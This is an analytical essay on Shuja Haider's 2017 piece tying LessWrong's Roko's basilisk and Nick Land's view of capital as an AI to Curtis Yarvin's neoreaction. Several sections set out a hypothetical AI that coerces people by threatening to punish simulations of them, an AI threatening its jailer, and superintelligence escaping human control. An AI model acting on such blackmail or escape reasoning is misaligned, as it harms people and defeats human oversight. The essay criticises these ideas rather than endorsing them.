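# Shuja Haider's "The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel": an essay on rationalism, neoreaction and AI

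## Shuja Haider and the 2017 essay

*The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* is an essay by the writer and musician Shuja Haider about artificial intelligence and the far right. Viewpoint Magazine published it on 28 March 2017, two months into Donald Trump's first presidency. Haider connects an online forum whose members worry about dangerous AI to a small circle of writers who want to abolish democracy, and connects those writers to the companies of Silicon Valley. He concludes that the danger lies with the people who own and build machines now, rather than with killer robots in the future.

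Haider came to the subject as a critic, and much of his criticism is about country music. The reading list for *KYE Extra*, a Know Your Enemy podcast episode with Haider as the guest, includes his 2015 Viewpoint essay on the singer Johnny Paycheck, two 2018 pieces for the online magazine Popula, and "The Invention of Twang", published in The Believer in 2019. It also includes a Viewpoint essay about interracial love songs in country music, which came out four weeks before the one on AI. Haider has worked as an editor at Viewpoint and Popula. According to the author's note to a book review in Bookforum, he has also written for the New York Times, The Guardian, the New Republic and BuzzFeed. He is not the same person as Asad Haider, who is a founding editor of Viewpoint and the author of *Mistaken Identity*, according to Verso Books' author page *Asad Haider*.

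*Viewpoint Magazine* is a Marxist publication whose editors call themselves a "militant research collective" and say it is neither a socialist news source nor an academic journal. They write openly from the side of the working class and want theory to be useful to social movements. In keeping with that aim, Haider's essay, though full of French philosophy and internet gossip, ends with a call to action. The editors also hold that history moves through unexpected encounters and that nobody can predict its course from the start. Haider opens in a similar spirit, with the second *Back to the Future* film and the thought that time is more like a chain of web links than a story.

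### The people and movements in the essay

LessWrong is an online forum on reasoning and AI, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Members of the community around it are known as rationalists, a name unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Yudkowsky skipped high school and college, and in 2000, as the magazine Arc recounts, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to bring about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. He later came to think that a superintelligence could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. His institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working to prevent that. Haider describes Yudkowsky's aim in 2017, fairly enough, as making sure that a future superintelligence wants to live in peace with its makers. Yudkowsky's standing has grown since. Watkins (2025), in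 *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile piece in the New Statesman, still counts him among the main intellectual sources of the AI industry, though he now opposes its central ambition.

Neoreaction (NRx) is an anti-democratic movement in internet writing. Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer, began it in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, and the philosopher Nick Land named it the Dark Enlightenment in 2012. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up capitalism and technological development. Left-wing accelerationists hope to direct these toward egalitarian ends, while Land, who is on the right, wants them to proceed without any such purpose.

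### The winter of 2017

When Haider wrote, neoreaction was obscure, but the alt-right, a loose name for a young, online far right that had backed Trump, was well known. After the election, American news sites published many profiles of its leading figures, and Eurozine's *The alt-right* calls many of these profiles "alarmingly deferential in tone". Critics urged journalists to stop using "alt-right", which they saw as a euphemism. Haider's essay dates from this period, when reporters were interested in neoreaction because it supposedly supplied the alt-right's ideas. In the weeks after the inauguration, they were asking whether Yarvin was in contact with the White House, which he denied.

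In London the argument was about LD50, a small art gallery in Dalston run by Lucia Diego, which had held a "neoreaction conference" in the summer of 2016. The speakers included Peter Brimelow, whom Haider calls a white supremacist, and Brett Stevens, who had praised the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik. When the conference became widely known in February 2017, campaigners called for the gallery to close. Shaw (2017), in *Row erupts as East London gallery accused of showing 'alt-right' and 'racist'*, reported the gallery's reply that the Left had taken over the cultural sphere and that anyone who disagreed was now vilified and threatened. On 25 February some 250 to 300 people picketed the building, according to two participants, Apollo and E. A., in *Londoners Protest to Shut Down LD50 Gallery*. On 14 March the campaign announced victory, and Artnet News' *Grassroots Campaign Shuts Down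 Far-Right East London Gallery* reported that LD50 had closed.

Haider, writing two weeks later, says that protesters forced the gallery to shut down. That was a fair summary of the news in March, but by 8 May LD50 was putting on a new show called "Corporeality", according to Hackney Citizen's *Controversial LD50 gallery in Dalston launches new exhibition* (2017).

More importantly, the essay predates major changes in both neoreaction's influence and AI. In 2017 a writer could still treat neoreaction as a curiosity whose ties to power were a matter of rumour. The philosopher Yuk Hui, who also published an essay on neoreactionaries that year, wrote in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025) that the November 2024 election had let them into the White House through the vice president, J. D. Vance. AI has changed even more. Haider was writing more than five years before ChatGPT, and his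 examples are Google's translation software, an image program that saw dogs everywhere, and a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours.

### The argument in order

Haider argues that people who build learning machines pass their own values on to them, so the political culture of Silicon Valley concerns everyone. Neoreaction is an extreme wing of that culture, but in his account neoreactionaries have invented very little. They say openly what respectable believers in markets and merit already assume, that the people at the top are there because they are better. Machines built in such a society will carry its inequalities forward, even without a superintelligence. Haider therefore thinks people should ask who owns the machines and who builds them. The essay closes by telling "the rest of us" to shut down the machine, by which he means capitalism.

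He takes twelve short chapters to get there. Stripped of the digressions, which are a good part of the pleasure of reading it, the argument has six steps:

1. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Haider reads this story, Roko's basilisk, as a case of a prediction that produces its own result.
2. Nick Land had a word for such things, "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself real. He had also described capitalism itself as an artificial intelligence invading from the future. "For Land, the Basilisk was already here," Haider writes.
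3. Curtis Yarvin supplied the politics that Land went on to adopt, in which a chief executive runs the state like a company and unhappy subjects may leave but not vote.
4. Mainstream liberals and conservatives had prepared the ground. Haider points out that The Atlantic printed the phrase "clash of civilizations" in 1990, and that in 1994 The New Republic ran excerpts from *The Bell Curve*, a book that put the poverty of minorities down to lower intelligence. Neoreactionaries only drew the "extreme yet necessary conclusions".
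5. Machine learning gives these assumptions a new way to spread. A program that learns from examples picks up the prejudices in its data, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay showed in March 2016, when Twitter users had it denying the Holocaust by the afternoon of its first day.
6. Left accelerationists want to put the technology of the future to egalitarian use. Haider calls that a worthy goal but thinks the ownership of existing machines is the more pressing matter.

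These steps need different kinds of support. Haider links the basilisk to Land by resemblance. Land was writing about capital as a machine in the 1990s, well before Roko's post, and Haider does not claim that either man took the idea from the other. The link from LessWrong to neoreaction is a claim about who read, met and employed whom, which records can confirm or refute. His main evidence is Michael Anissimov, who was media director at MIRI before he became a neoreactionary publisher. Researchers can test the claim about machine learning by measuring whether a program treats black and white defendants alike.

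Haider writes near the beginning that if builders transmit their values into machinery, then the culture of Silicon Valley has wide consequences. Much of the essay depends on that premise. Without it, the chapters on Roko, Land and Yarvin would be an entertaining history of some odd bloggers, with no bearing on AI. The question of ownership would still matter, because one can ask who profits from a recidivism algorithm, and who suffers from its errors, without having heard of these writers.

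### Two companion pieces

Haider wrote two other essays around this time that help to explain what he was doing. "Safety Pins and Swastikas", published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2017, argues that the frameworks of liberal identity politics and white nationalism have turned out to be compatible. It begins with a 2016 conference on identity politics that sounds like a gathering of progressives but was hosted by the National Policy Institute, a white nationalist organisation led by Richard Spencer, who popularised the term "alt-right". Spencer calls his programme "identity politics for white people" and his imagined white state "a safe space for Europeans". Haider notes that Spencer had studied in a Duke University graduate programme with a left-wing reputation and had written a master's thesis on the music criticism of the Marxist philosopher Theodor Adorno. Spencer's mentor,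 Paul Gottfried, was a student of Adorno's colleague Herbert Marcuse.

Joseph Gurl (2017), in *Safety Pins and Swastikas*, posted the essay to the discussion site MetaFilter that February and summed it up as being about the alt-right "co-opting" progressive methods. That would be a kind of theft, from which we could infer little about the methods themselves. Haider makes a stronger claim, because if the two frameworks really are compatible, something in the liberal one made it easy to take over. Spencer's vocabulary and education fit both readings. They show that he knew the material well, and a clever propagandist would borrow from whatever his opponents found persuasive.

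The second piece, *Postmodernism Did Not Take Place*, appeared in Viewpoint on 23 January 2018 and criticizes Jordan Peterson, the Toronto psychologist who had just published the self-help book *12 Rules for Life*. Peterson blames the disorder of modern life on "postmodern neo-Marxism", which he traces to the French philosophers Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault. Haider mocks the scholarship, saying that Peterson's book cites neither philosopher and relies on one secondary source by an admirer of Ayn Rand. His more serious charge is idealism, in the philosophical sense of treating ideas as what drives history. Peterson explains the troubles of a whole society, with its economy and institutions, by what a few people in Paris thought. Haider argues that this imposes a world of ideas on the real one, which is exactly what Peterson accuses his enemies of doing.

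Haider briefly discusses AI here. Peterson had announced a plan for an AI program, a "postmodern lexicon detector", that would scan university course descriptions and list the objectionable ones so students could avoid them. His colleagues talked him out of it. Haider calls the plan "machinic McCarthyism" and a strange way to stand up for free speech. Searches found no later writing by Haider on AI, and his author page at Popula lists pieces on cocktails, twin beds and red wine stains.

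In all three essays, Haider picks two parties who regard each other as enemies and looks for a premise they share: group identity for the liberals and Richard Spencer, merit for mainstream pundits and Nick Land, and the supreme power of ideas for Peterson and the postmodernists Peterson imagines. He traces an idea back through teachers, think tanks and magazines, and he likes to find the respectable press among its sources. In the Peterson essay it is New York magazine, where the columnist Jonathan Chait had repeated a version of the far right's story about Marxism and identity. Haider does some of this in his music criticism too. In a Bookforum review, he praises the journalist John Lingan for tracing a Virginia town's culture to its class divisions, and contrasts him with Vance, then known for the memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, who looks for a pure Southern culture.

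This method works well against people who think they have nothing in common with their opponents, but it can prove less than it seems to. Two groups may share a premise and disagree about everything that follows from it, and it matters a great deal which of them is in charge. A liberal who believes in meritocracy can still want schools, hospitals and votes for everyone. Haider's reply, in the essay on AI, would be that Land is more consistent than the liberal, since he "admits its implications". But that assumes the premise has those implications, which a liberal would deny, because one can believe that jobs should go to the able without believing that the poor are a lower breed.

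The Peterson essay also sets a standard that the earlier one has trouble meeting. If it is a mistake to explain a society by what some philosophers thought, Haider needs to explain why the opinions of Land, Yarvin and a few forum users should matter to the future of AI. He partly answers this by treating neoreaction as a symptom, an unusually frank expression of an economic order that would exist without it. Yet he also warns that "the further right Silicon Valley shifts, the more dangerous their machines will become", and he never quite settles whether the opinions are a symptom or a cause.

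## From Roko's basilisk to Nick Land's view of capital as an AI

Haider moves from Roko's basilisk to Land's theory of capitalism in only a few paragraphs. Whether the comparison holds depends on what Roko argued, which was stranger and more technical than Haider's version.

### Roko's argument

Roko published his post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", on 23 July 2010. He was an intern at Yudkowsky's institute at the time, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki is an online encyclopedia whose editors are hostile to LessWrong but have preserved much of the deleted material. The post was about the AI that the institute hoped to create. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, an aim he called coherent extrapolated volition.

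Such an AI would be benevolent and would prevent deaths, so more people would die each day it was delayed. Roko reasoned that it would therefore want people in the past to have worked harder on creating it. It might have committed itself to punishing anyone who had understood the dangers facing humanity but had given less than all their spare income to averting them. If those people were dead by then, it could punish simulations of them. Roko thought it would single out people who had considered this very argument, because they could best predict its behaviour. He admitted that this would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

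The future cannot affect the past, and Roko got around this difficulty with an unorthodox theory of choice. Under the standard theory, causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. *Roko's basilisk*, an entry in LessWrong's encyclopedia, illustrates the problem with this using a game between two identical copies of one person. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. A lone defector gets $15 and the other player nothing. Neither copy's choice causes the other's, so under causal decision theory both defect and get $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, each player chooses as though settling the result of a calculation that the other is also running, so both cooperate and get $10. The players need not live at the same time, and Roko saw that this might let a later agent put pressure on an earlier one.

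The LessWrong entry calls the earlier agent Alice and the later one, an AI, Bob. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice loses 10 if she gives her money and 100 if she is punished. Bob gains 50 if she gives, because it comes into existence sooner, and loses 1 if it punishes her.

| | Bob punishes refusal | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice −10, Bob +50 |
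| Alice refuses | Alice −100, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

By the time Bob can punish anyone, Alice has already given or refused. If she refused, punishing her only lowers Bob's payoff from 0 to −1. If Alice expects Bob to reason this way, she keeps her money.

Now suppose Alice can read Bob's program in advance and finds an unbreakable rule to punish refusal. Complying gives her −10 and refusing gives her −100, so she complies. Bob gains 50 and never has to lose 1 by punishing her. So a threat from the future can work in principle, but only because Alice could see the rule before she chose.

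Nobody in 2010 had a program to read. Alice may still suspect that a Bob with this rule will exist one day, and if she puts the chance above one in ten, she ought to pay, since a tenth of 100 is 10. But her suspicion would be the same whatever rule Bob has. Bob therefore does best to let her worry and then punish nobody, and once Alice realizes this, she has little reason to worry. She can also make it her policy never to pay blackmailers, in which case Bob could only lose 1 by having the rule. The argument also assumes that she should care what happens to a simulation of herself. If she regards the copy as someone else, the threat fails regardless of the numbers.

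Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and he did not want anyone to donate under its threat. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates and no extra donations, Roko replied that he sided with the mob. His other way out, the "trick" of the title, was to buy a lottery ticket and promise the winnings to AI research, on the theory that some version of the buyer wins in some branch of the quantum universe.

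### The ban, and Haider's retelling

Yudkowsky replied the next day, much of it in capital letters. He argued that people can give a blackmailing superintelligence a motive to carry out its threat only by thinking about it in sufficient detail, so they should not do this. He doubted that anyone, himself included, had enough detail. He then deleted the post and the discussion, saying that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and banned the topic.

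Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but had feared that some variant of it might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. This explanation came four years late, which is reason to be a little wary of it. It fits the doubt he had expressed in 2010, but fits less well with his complaint at the time that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He did take some danger seriously, even if it was not the one Roko had described.

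The ban lasted about five years, and outsiders assumed that the forum believed the idea it had forbidden. Bensinger (2015) disputed this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that the journalists who described them as terrified had not asked how many of them believed it. He was defending the forum, but RationalWiki's editors, who are hostile to it, also say that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong holds the basilisk to be true. They reasonably add that the forum's leading members did accept most of the premises, and they report that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them at greater risk. Nobody seems to have counted how many users believed the argument, and the ban made that harder to do.

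Haider's account in Viewpoint Magazine departs from this record in several places. He says the post caused "panic, outrage, and 'terrible nightmares'" among the rationalists. "Terrible nightmares" is Roko's own phrase, and it refers to one person at the institute who had already been worrying about the scenario. "Panic" has some basis in the alarmed comments and the deletion, but it exaggerates the forum's reaction.

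He also says that the idea may seem silly to readers who do not understand "Bayesian decision theory". That theory is the ordinary practice of weighing outcomes by their probabilities and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. A reader can accept it and still find Roko's threat empty, because the argument needs timeless decision theory, which Haider never mentions.

Two other changes matter more, because they bring the basilisk closer to Land. First, Haider's AI has a "survival instinct" and wants to hasten its own birth. Roko's AI tortures people out of concern for human welfare, which makes it a sort of satire on utilitarianism. An AI that tortures people in order to exist is a predator, much closer to Land's picture of capital. Second, Haider takes Yudkowsky to mean that Roko had given the future AI the idea, since it would one day find the post in its archive. This makes the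 story about a text that produces the thing it describes, whereas Yudkowsky's worry was about a human predicting the AI, and would apply even if the AI never read LessWrong.

The affair includes a real example of that, but Haider leaves it out. The basilisk got most of its influence from being treated as dangerous. Yudkowsky banned the topic to stop the idea from spreading, but the ban made it famous, and by 2014 the magazine Slate was calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time."

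### How Land came to see capital as a machine

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and was the best-known member of its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which mixed French theory with science fiction, jungle music and the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. Haider says Sadie Plant set up the unit after joining the faculty in 1995. In 1997 a university official told a journalist that the unit had never officially existed, because Plant had not filed the paperwork, though he conceded that an office had its name on the door.

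The theory came from Paris, where Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari argued in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) that capitalism dissolves the ties of place and custom that had kept production in order. They called this process deterritorialization. A peasant bound to an estate, for example, becomes a worker who can sell his labour anywhere. Capitalist societies also restore old forms of authority to control these movements. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to move further toward the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they borrowed from Nietzsche. Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), claiming that nineteenth-century workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of factory labour and their escape from the village.

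Cunningham (2015) points out in *A Marxist heresy?* that these books were responses to the uprisings of May 1968. But Land and his friends took them up in a Britain whose politicians said there was no alternative to the market. Land kept the idea of acceleration but eventually gave up the hope that it would lead to anything other than capitalism.

A firm makes a profit, spends it on better machines, and makes a larger profit. Its rivals have to do the same or close. As a result, more and more labour and material goes into making machines more capable, without anyone needing to intend it. Land supposes that this ends in an intelligence with no further use for people. In the essay "Machinic Desire", he reverses cause and effect, so that the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of the resources of "its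 enemy", humanity. Haider presents this as the CCRU's answer to Reagan and Thatcher, but d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, dates "Machinic Desire" to 1993, two years before Plant arrived.

Land gave his talk "Meltdown" in the spring of 1994 at a Warwick conference called Virtual Futures. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), an extract from a New Yorker profile, reports that he spoke at ten in the morning to an audience worn out by the previous night's rave. The text of the talk describes social order crumbling in "auto-sophisticating machine runaway". Much later, in a blog post called "Monkey Business", Land argued more drily that people make tools for their own purposes, but that under modern capitalism the growth of the tools becomes the purpose.

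As far as I can see from the argument's structure, a sympathetic economist could fairly say that none of it needs the time travel. They could accept the feedback between profit and machinery while rejecting the idea of an invasion from the future.

Telling the story backwards adds dread and makes resistance seem pointless, but nothing in the forward version supports the idea that it is. Firms do close, and governments break up monopolies and ban products.

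Land's idea of hyperstition dates from the same period. He described it as "equipoised between fiction and technology". Haider insists that it is more than a self-fulfilling prophecy because the prediction generates the result, but this is true of any self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Land mostly adds an interest in stories and the hope that a writer could start such a process on purpose. The CCRU called its own writings "theory-fiction".

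Benjamin Noys, a critic on the left, named the wider tendency as a criticism, first calling it "Deleuzian Thatcherism" and then, in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), accelerationism. Kritik Bakış's repost of the New Yorker profile dates the second term to 2008, which would mean that Noys used it before the book came out. According to Haider, Noys objected to a misreading of Marx in which capitalism creates the conditions of its own collapse, so radicals should urge it on. Cunningham makes a related criticism of Land, arguing that Marx could call capitalism progressive because he judged it from the standpoint of a society that would come after it. Land gives up that later society, so he can no longer explain what capitalism's speed is progress toward.

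### "The Basilisk was already here"

Haider's line is the best sentence in his essay, and it runs together a threat, a belief and a market.

Roko's threat works only on someone who can predict it. If Alice has never thought about Bob, or cannot tell what he would do, his rule has no effect on her. A bank run requires many believers but no Bob, since the depositors' fear is enough to cause it without a future agent to reward or punish them. The growth of capital, as Land describes it, requires neither believers nor such an agent. A factory owner who has never heard of Land will still buy the new machine if her competitors have bought it. Roko's AI also spares those who help it, whereas humanity is raw material for Land's AI whether or not people help.

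Land also writes about capital as though it had aims, which can be harmless shorthand. A biologist may say that a gene "wants" to copy itself, meaning only that the genes that got copied are the ones still around. Capital "wants" to grow in the same sense. But a gene makes no plans, and the biologist's shorthand doesn't imply that some perfect organism is arranging its own evolution from the future. Land makes roughly that inference about capital, and a reader would have to accept it to conclude that the basilisk is "already here".

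A more generous reading, probably closer to what Haider cares about, is that most people already work for a system that rewards those who serve it and makes life hard for those who do not. Near the end of the essay he says that Elon Musk need not wait for a superintelligence to reward him, and that the rest of us need not wait to become "productive machines". The comparison is apt on this reading, but the idea is Haider's and an old Marxist one. Land is not much concerned with whether the workers are coerced. The threat of losing her wages is also an ordinary one for a worker, made in the present by people who can carry it out and often profit from doing so, and no exotic decision theory is needed to explain why she complies.

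The record suggests that Land did not influence Roko's post. RationalWiki traces the post's ideas to the forum and the institute, citing a February 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong about an AI that threatens to simulate its jailer, a second post in March on blackmail across time, and discussions at the institute by that July. Land does not appear in this history. If he and the rationalists share a source, it is more likely the technological enthusiasm of the 1990s. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* observes that what Land said about technology in a 1990s television documentary was close to what Wired printed every month, and that the gothic atmosphere set him apart.

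### Land against AI safety

The main objection to pairing Land with LessWrong is that they want opposite things. Yudkowsky began "on the side of the machines", as Arc puts it, and as a young man looked forward to digital beings that would replace humans or merge with them. The likeness would have been much stronger if Haider had compared Land with the young Yudkowsky. But by the time he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky was warning that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This AI is extremely capable but has an idiotic goal. The example relies on what philosophers of AI call the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone will not make a superintelligence kind, so its makers have to get its goals right.

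Land rejects the thesis. In a post called "Will-to-Think", he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would vastly increase his intelligence but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks refusing the pill is self-defeating, because it means relying on something other than intelligence to judge what is right, and he asks what that could be. He also thinks that those who refuse will lose to those who accept. In his view, holding an AI to human values means forbidding it to think.

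When LessWrong users argued over these posts in 2025, one pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer pill, or study ethics first to learn which changes he should fear. Others complained that Land never engages with the thesis. Its defenders already grant that almost any intelligent agent will seek knowledge, resources and its own survival, because these help with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to make smiley faces will also try to become more intelligent so that it can make more of them. Land needs to show that such an AI would abandon that goal and pursue intelligence for its own sake, and critics could find no argument for that.

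A defender of Land offered one, suggesting that curiosity grows with intelligence from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because the animals share an evolutionary history that an AI would not, and very intelligent people have devoted themselves to chess, God and the accumulation of money. A more careful participant thought both sides were wrong, because thinking hard tends to change a person's values without determining what they will become. That seems right about people, and it is some reason to doubt the thesis in its simplest form, but it gives us little reason to hope that a superintelligence's values will change in our favour.

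Land's point about competition is harder to dismiss. If companies and states that let their machines develop freely outcompete those that restrain them, unrestrained machines may well prevail. Yudkowsky fears this outcome. He and Land can agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether to welcome it. The forecast doesn't settle that, since a plague that killed everyone would also have prevailed. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects more generally that Land treats selection as a test of worth, so that whatever survives "is taken to deserve survival".

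Haider's own essay contains support for this objection. He reports that Land used the phrase "Human Security System" for the means by which society prevents people from merging with technology. Haider aptly applies the phrase to a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, where researchers drew up principles for AI. In Land's scheme, the people trying to make AI safe are part of that system, which would be odd if they belonged to the same current of thought as Land.

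The pairing has since become more common because Land has become famous. The venture capital firm a16z has discussed him on its podcast as Silicon Valley's favourite Dark Enlightenment philosopher, and The Spectator has interviewed him. In May 2026, The Paris End (2026) reported on the Melbourne launch of Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands*, the first book-length appraisal of Land's work. Lê had written most of it in 2017 and 2018, when Land had far fewer readers. Mind Matters (2026) quotes Lê on Land's doctrine that capitalism serves "the human species' extinction" by creating a superintelligence, which Land's admirers in the technology business might be expected to object to.

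Tucker Carlson held up a picture of the CCRU's occult diagram, the Numogram, on his show in 2025, and his guest Conrad Flynn blamed the group for a coming AI apocalypse. Flynn mistook a resemblance for a cause. Haider was more careful, but his essay invites the same mistake. Adina Glickstein, who describes the episode in Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November*, thinks Land was right that capital is a vast force beyond any individual's control, but wrong to regard the outcome as settled. In her view, companies are using talk of technological inevitability as cover for a class war. She reaches nearly the same conclusion as Haider without mentioning Roko.

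## Curtis Yarvin, neoreaction and the claimed overlap with LessWrong

By 2012 Nick Land had left academia and moved to Shanghai, where he wrote travel guides and newspaper columns. That year he adopted the doctrine of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger whose prose, Haider says, is closer to Dungeons and Dragons than to Deleuze and Guattari. Haider uses Yarvin to connect French theory to California. Yarvin had a plan of government, which Land's theory of capital lacked, and a software company, Urbit, in which the venture capitalist Peter Thiel had invested.

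### The state as a company

Yarvin published "A Formalist Manifesto" on 22 April 2007 on 2blowhards, a blog where he had been a regular commenter. He began by saying that he had been pottering about in his garage and had decided to "build a new ideology". The same manifesto was the first post on his own blog, Unqualified Reservations. Emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin* (2025) dates that post to 24 April.

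According to Emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), part of a critical series on a political blog, Yarvin treats violence as an engineering problem, not a moral one. He rejects pacifism because it does not stop violence. He rejects social justice, by which he means equal shares of limited resources, because nobody knows how to equalise things and the result would not last. He proposes rules instead. He argues that people fight when they want the same thing and cannot tell who would win, so they would have no reason to fight if everyone knew in advance who owned what. The "formalism" of the title is his plan to find out who really holds power in a country and record it as property, much as a company keeps a register of shareholders.

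As in a company, the owners appoint a chief executive, who governs without elections. Residents are customers, and those who dislike the service can move to another state. The political scientist Albert Hirschman had described two responses to a bad institution, voice (complaining, voting, taking part) and exit (leaving). Yarvin's system would abolish voice and rely on exit. A ruler who governs badly should lose residents and then revenue, until the owners replace him, so nobody has to trust him to be good.

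This works for supermarkets because a shopper can switch in an afternoon. A family leaving a country may have to give up a house, two jobs and a language, and another country has to let them in. The company they want to leave also runs the police and the border, and it would profit from letting the old and the sick go while keeping the engineers. Yarvin once proposed dividing the world into small parcels, each with its own dictator, so that competition would keep the dictators decent. Scott Alexander, a blogger and early LessWrong contributor, complains in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* that Yarvin never explained what would happen if the dictators were evil. Nor did Yarvin explain how the parcels fit with his other plan, a king of America, which would leave Americans with few places to go.

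Haider connects the idea of exit to "seasteading", the building of floating states outside any country's jurisdiction. Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, promoted seasteading, and Thiel was once his main backer. Exit is a practical option for billionaires, which may be why the doctrine found patrons among them.

Yarvin also had to explain why so few educated people agreed with him. Emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025) quotes a 2007 passage in which he described journalists and professors as members of "essentially one large institution" with few ideological quarrels. He later named it the Cathedral, and his followers add the civil service to it. Yarvin thinks that nobody directs it, and that it descends from the Puritan church and still suppresses dissent, though its creed is now equality and democracy.

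Yarvin is right that people who work in the same institutions come to think alike. But he can fit almost anything into his theory, because when professors disagree he calls their differences marginal. Haider's examples from the respectable press are also evidence against the theory, although he does not use them that way. Guardians of an egalitarian creed would hardly have printed "clash of civilizations" in The Atlantic, which Land called the "core Cathedral-mouthpiece", or excerpts from *The Bell Curve* in The New Republic.

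It is hard to know how much of this Yarvin means. The editor of the online archive of Unqualified Reservations warns that Yarvin expects readers to "add [their] own salt". Land has written admiringly of the "vast structures of historical irony" in Yarvin's work. Haider calls it "shitposting", or posting to provoke and derail, and argues that the provocation hides fairly conventional politics.

### The Dark Enlightenment

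Michael Anissimov, one of Yarvin's admirers, admitted that few of them had read more than a fraction of his output. Land seems to have read all of it. In 2012 he arranged it into a sequence of essays called "The Dark Enlightenment", which became the movement's main text. He drew on a 2009 essay in which Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," and used Hirschman's terms to explain what Thiel wanted instead of democracy. One of Land's provisional examples of exit is white flight, when prosperous white families left for the suburbs in the middle of the twentieth century.

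Land argues that democracy destroys itself because each voter gains by voting for a share of what other people produce, and no voter gains by holding back. In his account, the productive support more and more of the unproductive until the system fails. The New Yorker profile that Kritik Bakış reposted compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each adding one more cow. According to the profile, Land's main contribution was to be cheerful about the collapse, which he expected to clear the way for runaway growth under a digital superintelligence.

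Haider finds Land's infatuation with Yarvin hard to understand, but a blog post he quotes later in his Viewpoint Magazine essay largely explains it. Land wrote in the post that "Neoreaction is Accelerationism with a flat tire." If capitalism is an accelerating machine, Land has to explain why it has not yet reached its destination. On this view, the Cathedral slows it down by diverting the economy's momentum into welfare and bureaucracy and calling this progress, and getting rid of democracy would let capitalism accelerate again.

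Yarvin wants a state so secure that nobody bothers to fight over it, while Land wants a process that nobody controls. A chief executive who owned a country would have good commercial reasons to shut down a machine that threatened to exterminate its residents, since they would be his customers. Alexander thinks the two men's followers mixed for social reasons and that the philosophies were never naturally compatible.

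### Did neoreaction come from LessWrong?

Haider bases the connection on "An Establishment Conservative's Guide to the Alt-Right", a 2016 article on the right-wing site Breitbart. In it, Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos wrote that neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". Their portrait of the alt-right was flattering, and they had an interest in tracing the movement to clever people. Haider accepts their account without checking it and adds that dispassionate thought experiments had led some users "to dark places".

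Yarvin's manifesto can't have come out of LessWrong, because Yudkowsky founded the site in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, almost two years after the manifesto appeared. Yudkowsky had been writing on an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias, since November 2006, so Yarvin could have read him before inventing formalism. But neither Breitbart nor Haider offers evidence that Yarvin took any ideas from that blog, and Haider traces his ideas to the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle and to libertarian economists.

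It is much more plausible that LessWrong gave Yarvin readers. In *Geeks for Monarchy*, an early report for TechCrunch, Finley (2013) wrote that readers might have seen neoreactionaries on LessWrong and Hacker News, "having cryptic conversations about 'Moldbug' and 'the Cathedral.'" When LessWrong users discussed the Breitbart article after Trump's victory, one objected that the forum had not caused neoreaction. He suggested that Yudkowsky and Yarvin both attracted a certain kind of contrarian nerd, and that a few of these people carried links from one site to the other.

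One prominent example was Anissimov, who had been media director at MIRI and whom the futurist Ray Kurzweil had quoted in *The Singularity Is Near*. He left MIRI in 2013 and later published *A Critique of Democracy* and then *Idaho Project*, which he advertised as "a white nationalist manifesto". Haider says he left because of a "hostile work environment". This seems to be a joke about Yudkowsky's opinion of neoreaction, since Haider cites no account of the departure.

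Haider also says that Anissimov opened a competing forum, More Right. The announcement on LessWrong, *More Right Launched*, describes a group blog with comments closed except in a monthly thread. Its founders say they began with research in cognitive science on "the failings of human reasoning" and ended up reading nineteenth-century writers who denounced democracy. This is the best evidence for Haider's claim, because neoreactionaries are describing their own path from LessWrong's main subject to Yarvin's politics. Their conclusion doesn't follow from the research, though, because kings also reason badly and can't be voted out.

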